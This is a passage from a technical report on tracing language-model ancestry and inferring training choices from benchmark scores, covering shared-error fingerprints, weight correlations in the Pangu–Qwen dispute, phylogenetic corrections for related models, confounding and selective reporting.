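| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | P's unusual errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
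| P | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | |
| T | 78 | 71 | 61 | 42 | 8 of 10 |
| U | 81 | 69 | 58 | 40 | 1 of 10 |

Across the four tests, P's totals correlate at 0.998 with T's and 0.997 with U's. Both correlations are high simply because Test 1 is easy and Test 4 is hard for all three models, so the totals can't be used to choose between the two suspects.

Now suppose that a child repeats each of its parent's unusual errors with a probability of 0.8, and an unrelated model with a probability of 0.1. Each repeated error is then 8 times as likely if the suspect is a child, and each error not repeated is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22 times as likely. For T, the combined ratio is

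8⁸ × 0.22² ≈ 800,000

in favour of descent. For U it is about 95,000 to 1 against. These ratios are too large, because they assume that the questions are independent, and a model that misunderstands one topic may miss several questions about it. Still, ten answers distinguish two suspects that four benchmark totals cannot.

The argument depends on the errors being unusual, and many are not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. This restriction matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right.

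| Data | Models | Questions | Expected from random wrong choices | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Most of those pairs can't be parent and child, so agreement above chance is very weak evidence of descent.

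Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture is often secret, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated job applicants, the effect of sharing a company was not significant. The regression explained 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement, depending on the dataset. Undisclosed lineage could account for some of the rest, but so could shared training data.

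More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the regression controlled for whether the same company made them. On Helm, the coefficients imply 13.5 extra points of agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, about six times the effect of sharing a company. One possible reason is that the questions strong models still miss include some with a faulty answer key, where two strong models choose the same correct option and are both marked wrong. More recently, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. An observer who found many shared errors between two leading models could therefore easily infer a common ancestor when the errors are due to the models' high accuracy.

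Some pairs of models agreed unusually often when both were wrong. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect from a vision model that Meta built on a related text model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related. Such close agreement would be very surprising if the models had been trained independently, but it doesn't show how they are connected.

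### How error rates affect the overlap

A simpler measure counts how often two models are both wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it is a poor guide to lineage. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of two models that judge the same false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the rate at which both accept a false claim is

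p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. If both error rates are 20% and ρ is 0.36, the overlap is 4% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers the overlap to 8.2%. If one model's error rate then rises to 25%, the overlap goes back up to 9.5%, although the errors are no more correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 open models from five families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average ρ was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the overlap was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type, ρ was 0.42 within families and 0.35 between them, while the overlap was slightly lower within families, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. The overlap for individual pairs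 ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An analyst looking for related models should therefore use a measure that accounts for error rates.

True-or-false claims are also less informative than multiple-choice questions for tracing descent. Each claim has only one wrong answer, so there is no unusual wrong option that two models could both choose because of a common origin.

### Testing a suspected parent

A provenance test has to show that a suspect model resembles its suspected parent more than it resembles unrelated models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses unrelated models as controls. It measures how often the suspect's next token matches the suspected parent's and how often it matches each control's, and it reports descent only if the first rate is significantly higher than all the others. This avoids a fixed threshold, which would be hard to choose because heavy fine-tuning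 leaves less similarity than light fine-tuning. But if none of the controls shares the suspected parent's training data, the test could wrongly report descent for an unrelated model that does.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for unusual errors directly. Their method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and keeps 40 that meet four conditions:

- The source model's answer is wrong.
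- The answer stays the same when the options change order.
- The source prefers that answer to the alternatives by a wide margin.
- An unrelated model rarely gives it.

The suspect then answers each question with the options in four different orders. Its score is the share of these 160 answers that match the source's.

One comparison used Qwen2.5-7B as the source model and counted how often two other models gave the same answers. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version matched it 32 times and Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model, matched it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Random guessing among four options would produce 10 matches on average.

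The main test of Stemma used 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in seven lineage groups. Of the 770 pairs, 98 were related. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be misclassified as related, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. When the researchers varied system prompts and sampling settings on 91 deployed versions, the detection rate was 93.5%.

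Stemma's large lead over other methods is partly due to differences in prompt format. When the base models were tested with plain text and many of the suspects through chat templates, the method that uses control models ordered only 55.6% of pairs correctly, which is close to chance. When both groups were tested with plain text, that method ordered 98.8% correctly and Stemma 96.5%, although Stemma still detected more relatives at the 1% threshold. An outsider who can use a closed model only through a chat service faces the harder case of mismatched formats.

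At a 1% false-positive rate, an analyst who tests a suspect against 1,000 unrelated models should expect about ten false matches, and has an 88% chance of finding the true parent if it is also on the list. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn that a score is not proof and should never be the only basis for an accusation. They also count distilled models as relatives, so an analyst can't tell from a match whether one model was built from the other's weights or trained on its outputs.

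*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models using only the distribution of their single-token answers. When the test judges whether two samples come from the same model, its false-match and missed-match rates are both 7.3%. Those rates apply to recognising the same model again, which is easier than recognising its descendants. The paper found that answers from Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as an in-house model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model typically are to each other. It presents this as a statistical finding about the outputs and makes no claim about intent.

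The same paper found that Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA built from a Llama model, gave answers closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. The paper attributes this to heavy post-training. If that training included text generated by another family's models, a test that compares outputs might correctly identify the source of the text but miss the model Nemotron was built from.

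### Sets of likely ancestors

A model may have several ancestors, for example when someone fine-tunes a fine-tune. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of candidates instead of a single best match. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the target and every candidate on many prompts.
2. Find the candidate that is closest relative to the average.
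3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt, many times over, and check how often chance makes some candidate look this close.
4. If that happens at most 5% of the time, move the candidate into the set and start again with the others. Otherwise stop.

The set should contain every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time, given enough prompts and standard statistical conditions. In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. The full collection had 455 models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to leading models.

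The guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor but not the risk of including an unrelated model. The procedure tests whether all candidates are equally far from the target, and unrelated models can also differ in distance. If an unrelated model was trained on the same web pages as the target, enough prompts will make its closeness statistically significant. The small average set size suggests that this was rare in the experiment. Qiu and colleagues present such sets as a first screening before closer checks, which seems right.

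### Reconstructing a whole tree

None of these output similarities indicates which of two models came first. Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction from a side effect of fine-tuning, which makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples. A child inherits this increase from its parent and then adds one of its own. For every possible parent f and child m, they calculate the average change in log-probability on each task's examples. The score for that link is

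largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

Suppose a base model R has a child M, fine-tuned on maths, and M has a child C, fine-tuned on translation. From M to C, only translation rises, by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. From R to C, maths rises by 0.8 and translation by 0.5, so the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. From C to M, translation falls by 0.5 and nothing rises, so the score is −0.5. The method therefore correctly selects M over R as the parent of C. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

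Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees they built themselves, each with seven or nine models. The table shows the share of models matched to the correct parent.

| Method | With the training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every model a child of the root | 32% | 32% |
| Output similarity | 62% | 51% |
| Tree with the highest total score | 74% | 56% |
| Matching sets of tasks | 84% | 50% |

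The last method estimates which tasks each model's ancestors learned and looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer. It did best with the actual training examples, which an outsider will rarely have. With similar examples, the highest-scoring tree was only slightly better than output similarity, and on the trees based on Llama-3.1-8B it matched just 23% of models correctly.

All these results assume that the analyst knows the root and every task used in training, and that no model is missing from the tree. When Ogawa and colleagues compared the weights directly, they recovered every link, though not its direction. The methods differ greatly in what they require:

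| Evidence | Needed from the possible parent | Needed from the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | Text | Text | Tree without direction |
| Probabilities of fixed passages | Probabilities for supplied text | The same | Map of distances |
| Unusual wrong answers | Next-token scores | Text | Score for each pair |
| Set of likely ancestors | Text | Text | List of candidates |
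| Traces of fine-tuning | Probabilities for supplied text | The same, plus the list of tasks | Tree with direction |
| Weight statistics | Weights | Weights | Score for each pair |

Stemma can therefore test whether a closed model descends from an open one, but it can't normally test the reverse. An analyst who suspects that an open model learned from Claude or GPT has to use methods that need only text from both models, which are the methods most sensitive to hidden prompts.

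### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro

A model's lineage can remain in dispute even when both models' weights are available. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its internal networks, called experts, to process each token. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to create the experts and then continuing training.

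The evidence came from Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. In every layer of a model, they measured how widely the weights spread in the four matrices that control attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other. They rescaled the resulting four curves to the same mean and variance, then correlated each with the corresponding curve from another model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

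Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents. The curves stayed almost the same after fine-tuning and similar in a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled. Other layers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched closely. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that HonestAGI had pointed to a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

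The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some code, which is consistent with its reply, but it is little evidence about the weights. The correlation of 0.927 is more serious evidence, though weaker than it first seemed. Curves that change smoothly from layer to layer can correlate strongly by coincidence, and twelve models are a small sample for judging how often that happens. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later tested the same measure on models with independent origins and found high values for them too, while two other weight-based methods gave values near zero. The correlation therefore can't settle whether Huawei reused weights. Training logs or early saved versions of Pangu would be much better evidence.

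### From the parent to the training recipe

Identifying a model's parent doesn't reveal how the developer trained it afterwards. A good fingerprint must barely change during post-training, so it carries little information about the choices an observer wants to infer. *Who Built This Model?* compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five relatives whose post-training varied and included example-based tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. All the similarities were at least 0.996. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that two reasoning models tuned from Qwen2.5-7B with different aims kept nearly the same curves. Such a fingerprint would place all these models in the right family but wouldn't distinguish a heavy emphasis on maths from a light one.

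The changes that Ogawa and colleagues measure come closer to revealing a training recipe because they point to particular tasks. With the actual training examples, the sign of the change correctly indicated whether a task was in a model's history in 86% of cases. With similar examples, it detected a model's most recent task 78% of the time, but the tasks of its ancestors only 46% of the time. But the analyst has to supply the list of possible tasks, which is part of what the developer of a closed model withholds.

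## Why one correlation pattern can have several causes

Even when two developers' models are unrelated, a difference between their scores can have many causes, because most things that affect scores change together. A new release usually has more training compute, newer pretraining data and different post-training than its predecessor, and its developer may also have tested it differently.

### A causal diagram

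A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A reasonable diagram for benchmark scores has these arrows:

| Cause | What it directly affects |
|---|---|
| Developer | Compute, pretraining data, post-training, test settings |
| Release date | Compute, pretraining data, post-training, which benchmarks exist |
| Compute, pretraining data, post-training | The model's abilities |
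| Abilities, test settings | Scores |
| Developer, scores | Which models and results become public |

Suppose the analyst suspects that extra coding practice in post-training raised a developer's coding scores. In the diagram, post-training affects abilities, which affect scores. But the developer also chose the pretraining data, which affects the same abilities. A company that cares about coding will probably emphasise it at both stages, so heavy coding practice in post-training will accompany high coding scores even if the pretraining data alone raised them. The developer's priorities are a confounder, a common cause of the suspected choice and of something else that affects the result. Comparing developers with identical pretraining data would remove this problem, but developers usually withhold that data.

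Jin and colleagues use a smaller diagram, in which the base model affects every ability and fine-tuning intervenes on particular abilities. This diagram suits public fine-tunes, where an analyst can hold the base model fixed, but not a closed developer's models.

### Two causes with the same covariance matrix

Even unlimited data can't always separate two causes. Let g be general capability and t the amount of coding training. Suppose the two are unrelated across models and each has a variance of 1. Benchmark 1 tests coding and benchmark 2 doesn't, so that

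benchmark 1 = g + t and benchmark 2 = g

The variance of benchmark 1 is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of benchmark 2 is 1. The benchmarks share only g, so their covariance is 1.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Benchmark 2 | 1 | 1 |

This calculation gives the same matrix, [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whether t is coding practice in post-training, the amount of code in the pretraining data, or a combination with half its variance from each stage. Scores from 10,000 models would give these four numbers more precisely but wouldn't help the analyst determine the stage, which statisticians would call unidentifiable.

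Adding benchmarks helps separate the effects of pretraining and post-training only if the two stages affect scores on those benchmarks differently. For example, scores on a third test might improve with coding practice in post-training but not with code in pretraining. That would have to be established by experiment, and the result may not hold for every base model, since the crossed fine-tuning experiments showed that the same data can have different effects on different base models.

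The matrix does rule out one explanation. If general capability were the only thing that varied, all four entries would be 1.

Scores from before post-training would also distinguish the two stages. If the coding training came in post-training, the base models' scores on both benchmarks would equal g, and every entry in their matrix would be 1. If it came in pretraining, the base models' matrix would already be [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Closed developers rarely release base models, so in practice an analyst has to compare an earlier and a later release from the same base. This assumes that the base really is the same and that the developer tested both releases in the same way, and often the only evidence for either is the developer's own statement. The comparison also misses any emphasis that both releases share.

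### Release date

Newer models are better at almost everything, so benchmark scores correlate more strongly across models released over a longer period. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute estimated how much of the general factor comes from this trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. The lines explained between 47% (for GSM8K) and 72% (for GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Trends of that strength would by themselves produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between the two tests, even if models released on the same day showed no correlation.

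Krakauer then subtracted the trends and ran PCA on the residuals. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with a mean of 0.82 before the adjustment, but also reports 0.82 as the mean for a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% implies a mean of about 0.87 for these five, so the trend probably accounts for more of the agreement than that comparison suggests. Some effect of date may also remain in the adjusted scores, because a straight line can't follow a sudden jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

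Zhu found a similar fall in the general factor's share, of 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. Among 58 model configurations with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger.

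Adjusting for date can also remove the effect an analyst is looking for. If every developer increased coding practice in the same years, the adjustment will remove that shared increase, and the adjusted scores will show only which developers did more or less than the rest. As Zhu points out, later models come with newer data, algorithms and post-training, so the trend includes real progress.

An analyst can avoid fitting a trend by comparing only models released within a few months of each other and, where the figures exist, trained with similar amounts of compute. This assumes that the models don't differ in any other relevant way, which is doubtful for pretraining data. It also leaves very few models to compare. In Krakauer's analysis, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from the year to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer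 concludes that developers had begun to specialise. But those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, and reliably distinguishing such correlations for one pair of benchmarks would take more than 40 models in each period.

Even within one developer's models, the effects of size and release date can be hard to separate. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how unusual the answers of 58 models were and looked for a trend over time within six developers' model families. Later releases gave less unusual answers, with a correlation of −0.27 (p = 0.042). Comparing small models and flagships separately weakened the correlation to −0.12 (p = 0.42), so part of the apparent change over time may have come from the mix of sizes.

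The method of analysis can also produce a pattern by itself. After removing the first component, without adjusting for date, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interpreted the more stable ones as trade-offs between skills, but most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining values must add up to almost zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average pairwise correlation of −0.25, however the models were trained.

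### Shared ancestry and effective sample size

Most statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but scores from related models are not. Biologists have the same problem when they compare species, and *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) explains it with a thought experiment. Two species differ in both brain weight and body weight, but two data points are too few to show that the traits are linked. If each species then gives rise to 100 nearly identical ones, an ordinary test on a sample of these 200 species will probably find a significant correlation, although the evidence is no better than before.

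Neither using rank correlations nor choosing the species at random solves the problem. In a simulated example with two groups of 20 related species, Felsenstein calculated that the data contained "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points".

A hundred fine-tunes of five base models have the same structure. If there are n models in all, m from each base, and ρ is the correlation between models that share a base, the effective sample size for a question about bases is

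n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At the correlation of 0.90 mentioned earlier for fine-tunes of one base, 20 fine-tunes from each of five bases have an effective sample size of 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 5.5. Using 1,000 fine-tunes of the same five bases would raise it only to about 5.6.

Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, derived a general upper limit for family trees:

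effective sample size ≤ k × T / t

Here k is the number of branches that leave the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the tips. For estimating a trait of the common ancestor, 25 plant species counted as only 5.54 independent ones, and 49 mammal species as 6.11. If there are five base models and nine-tenths of the distance from the root to the tips lies between the root and each base model, the limit kT/t is 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6, which agrees with the other formula.

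Even that may overstate how independent the models are, because separately trained bases learn from much of the same web text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the first formula to the errors nine models from seven families made when judging short texts, and found that together they were worth about two independent judges. Errors on single questions may be more or less correlated than benchmark totals, so that figure doesn't carry over directly to the totals.

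The effective sample size depends on the question. Ané shows that adding species keeps improving an estimate of how two traits change together, because each pair of sibling species provides a new comparison. Jin and colleagues had 332 models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B. We can learn a lot from these models about how scores covary when people fine-tune that base, but they count as roughly one observation when we compare Qwen bases with Llama bases.

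### Correcting for ancestry

Felsenstein's correction analyzes the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. In this invented example, A1 and A2 are fine-tunes of base model A, and B1 and B2 are fine-tunes of base model B.

| Model | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 62 |
| A2 | 44 | 60 |
| B1 | 70 | 81 |
| B2 | 72 | 85 |

Treated as four independent models, they have a correlation of 0.98 between coding and maths (p = 0.016). The correction has three steps.

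1. Subtract one sibling from the other. A1 minus A2 is −4 in coding and 2 in maths, and B1 minus B2 is −2 and −4.
2. Average each pair of siblings and subtract the averages. A minus B is −29 and −22.
3. Divide each difference by its expected standard deviation. Suppose fine-tuning adds a variance of 1 and the bases themselves have a variance of 9. Each sibling difference then has a variance of 2. The difference between the averages has a variance of 9 + 9 + ½ + ½ = 19.

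The three scaled differences are independent. Their correlation is 0.77, with a p-value of 0.23, calculated around zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. Nearly all the apparent evidence came from the single difference between the two bases.

The correction assumes that the analyst knows the tree and that traits change by many small random steps. In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) broke the second assumption by simulating two unrelated traits that both jumped once on the branch leading to one of two groups. The corrected test often showed a significant relationship, and larger jumps made this more likely. A developer that rebuilt its training data once, improving coding and maths in all its later models, could produce the same false result. Uyeda and colleagues recommend testing a single event as a rival explanation and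 drawing the causal diagram.

The ancestry of language models also doesn't always form a tree, because someone can merge the weights of two fine-tuned models or train a student model on several teachers. Morley, Lehmberg and Kong note in *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios* that hybridisation between species violates core assumptions of these corrections. Merged models violate those assumptions too.

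When the full tree is unknown, Felsenstein suggests taking one pair of close relatives from each lineage and counting how often the two traits changed in the same direction. For language models, each pair could be a base model and one of its fine-tunes. Only the pairs need to be right, but this method discards at least half of the data. Five base models give five pairs, and even if the traits changed in the same direction in all five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

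### Which models and scores become public

A developer's choice of which models to release can create correlations. Suppose a developer trains nine models, one for each combination of a coding score and a maths score of 40, 50 or 60. Across all nine, the correlation between the two scores is zero. If the developer releases only the six models whose scores add up to at least 100, the correlation among the released models is −0.5. Outsiders would see a trade-off between coding and maths that came entirely from the release decision.

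Developers do choose among many versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Meta tested them on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Chatbot Arena let some developers keep their results private. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and also tested private variants during the study.

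Choosing the highest-scoring variant inflates the reported score, even if all the variants are equally good. With ten variants and a random error of 3 points in each score, the highest will be about 4.6 points too high on average. If one developer tests ten variants and another tests one, the resulting gap in their scores could look like a difference in training.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers can rarely compare a developer's figure with an independent one. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Selective reporting could therefore be a particular problem for claims about agentic coding.

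Economists often correct for selection with James Heckman's method, which jointly models whether a result appears and what the result is. It needs an instrument, something that affects whether a score gets published but not the score itself. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried the method without an instrument on published results from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from machine-learning papers. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation between publication and unexplained performance went to exactly +1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. The other estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image tests and −0.90 for machine translation.

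The paper suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Release dates seem a poor choice for language models, because models that came out before a benchmark existed also tend to be weaker.

A better remedy is to have one independent evaluator run every model on a fixed set of tests. The analyst should also set the rule for including models and tests before looking at the scores, as Zhu did. This works if the evaluator's choice of models doesn't depend on how well they were expected to do, but it still leaves out models that developers never released.

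### Which benchmarks attract attention

Tests attract attention when leading models do unexpectedly badly on them. Tests whose scores don't track general capability are therefore probably overrepresented in a score matrix, which makes models look more specialised than they would on a random set of tasks. Developers may then train for the popular tests, so the weakness can disappear within a release or two. A later analyst could mistake that improvement for a lasting change in the developers' priorities.

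Selecting individual questions can bias scores more directly. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a large set of questions correctly and make unrelated errors. If the benchmark's creators keep only the questions that A gets wrong, A will score zero and B will still score 80%, a difference caused entirely by using A as the filter.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, shows how to check whether filtering questions by models' responses has affected the scores. It kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer. It then compared 15 models from those families with three from other families on 2,345 questions, and concluded that the differences in scores reflected ability rather than the filtering. Three models is a small control group, but most benchmarks built this way could make the same comparison.

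### Negative controls

A negative control is a benchmark that the confounders should affect but the suspected training choice should not. Suppose one developer's models beat expectations by 8 points on agentic coding tests. The control might be a web research test with the same scaffold and effort settings but no programming. If the models also beat expectations by 5 points on that test, most of the coding advantage probably comes from the scaffold, the settings or a general skill with tools. Subtracting 5 from 8 leaves 3 points to attribute to an emphasis on coding in training.

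The subtraction assumes that the confounders affect both tests equally and that coding practice has no effect on the control. The second assumption is risky because practice with long programming tasks may well improve web research too, in which case the subtraction removes part of the effect. Code in the pretraining data is also likely to affect only the coding tests, so this control can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

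*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar idea to look for models optimised for particular tests. It estimated models' capabilities from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results, and again from ten on which they hadn't. Targeted training or selective reporting should make models look more capable on the first set. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of either. With so few benchmarks, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, and a developer could have trained for a test without reporting a score on it.

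### Sensitivity analysis

When the analyst can't measure a confounder, a sensitivity analysis shows how strong it would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest version, the false part of a difference between two developers is

γ × δ

where γ is the effect of one unit of the hidden cause on the score, and δ is how many more units one developer used. Suppose one developer's models lead by 10 points in coding after adjusting for general capability, and the hidden cause is the share of code in pretraining.

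| Effect of 10 extra percentage points of code | Difference in code share | Lead explained | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 percentage points | 1 point | 9 points |
| 2 points | 20 percentage points | 4 points | 6 points |
| 5 points | 20 percentage points | 10 points | 0 points |

Experiments on open models can help the analyst judge which row is realistic. Akter and colleagues added reasoning data to pretraining, which raised code scores by 19 points. Some of that gain was a general improvement, which the adjustment would remove. Still, it seems a pretraining difference could easily give a closed model a 10-point lead, though a 40-point lead would be much harder to explain that way.

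The method assumes that the analyst has thought of the right hidden cause and can set a realistic limit on its size. It turns "something else might explain this" into a numerical claim that other researchers can dispute, but it doesn't correct the estimate.

### The case for observational work

Despite these problems, observational studies have advantages over experiments. Because the scores already exist, an analyst can examine hundreds of released models on an ordinary computer without pretraining any new ones. They can also include closed models, which outsiders can't retrain and which are usually the ones people most want to know about.

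Correlation patterns can also rule out hypotheses without any knowledge of the training data. If a straight-line trend over time were the only reason benchmarks correlate, Krakauer's scores should have shown correlations near zero once adjusted for it. Instead the correlations averaged 0.71, and probably none of 10,000 random shuffles matched the first remaining component (p < 0.0001). Jin and colleagues found that the fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had almost identical component subspaces, which shouldn't have happened if each developer's methods gave its models a distinctive covariance.

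If a closed developer emphasised agentic coding in general, its model should have an advantage on several agentic coding tests, including ones that appeared after the model's release. If the advantage shows up on only one of them under matched settings, the developer probably didn't have that general emphasis. If it shows up on all of them, the cause could still be code in pretraining.

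## Checking the inference on models whose training is public

An analyst can control for all these causes and still infer the wrong training choice, and if the model is closed, nobody outside the company will find out. Analysts can count such mistakes by testing the inference on open-recipe models, whose training data and procedure are public. They hide the recipes, predict one specific choice for each model from the scores alone, and compare the predictions with the published recipes.

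### How a blind test would work

Suppose the question is whether programming tasks made up at least a quarter of the problems in a family's reinforcement learning. One researcher reads the training documents and records the answer for each family. Another, who has only the scores, follows five steps:

1. Before seeing any answers, write down the benchmarks, the method for removing the general factor and the form of the prediction rule.
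2. Set aside one whole family.
3. Fit the rule to the other families' scores and recorded answers.
4. Use it to predict yes or no for the family set aside.
5. Repeat this for every family, then compare the predictions with the record.

The hit rate is the share of yes predictions among families that made the choice, and the false-alarm rate is the same share among families that didn't. A study has to report both, because a rule that always predicts yes has a perfect hit rate.

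The training choice needs a definition as exact as "at least a quarter", since an analyst could defend almost any answer to whether a developer "focused on coding". A developer's training data is probably a better first target than the details of the algorithm. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) argues that the data mixture largely determines how well models perform after example-based tuning.

Leaving out whole families matters because a rule can learn to recognise closely related models. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) followed most of this design but used generated text instead of benchmark scores. Rane fine-tuned one small Qwen model twice on each of 18 datasets from five domains, and fixed the prompts, data splits and scoring program before training anything. A classifier trained on one of a dataset's two runs matched the other run to the right dataset 94% of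 the time. When it was trained on neither run and had to name only the domain, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Naming one of five domains should be easier than naming one of 18 datasets, so much of the first result came from recognising near-copies.

The test also needs a baseline that uses only size and release date. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that among open models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month. Training methods change over time too, so scores can predict a method just by revealing a model's age. In this invented example, the method became common in 2025:

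| Released | Families that used the method | Families that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 2 | 8 |
| 2025 or later | 8 | 2 |

Guessing yes for every newer family gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If a rule based on benchmark scores had rates of 80% and 25%, it would be slightly worse than guessing from the release date, though it would look useful without that comparison. Both rates would also be very uncertain. For example, eight hits out of ten give a 95% interval from 44% to 97%.

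### Predicting scores from documented choices

The largest relevant study, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), predicts benchmark scores from documented choices instead of inferring choices from scores. It records the architecture and training data of 92 open base models, including the shares of web text, code and books. One predictor used only model size and the number of training tokens, and a second could also use the other design choices. The table shows each predictor's average error, in points, on held-out models.

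| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens only | With design choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (completing a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Including the design choices reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The share of code was one of the most informative choices. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code tended to do better than expected on HumanEval and worse on language tests. To check such patterns, Liu and colleagues pretrained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results mostly matched these patterns, but one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%, contrary to the prediction.

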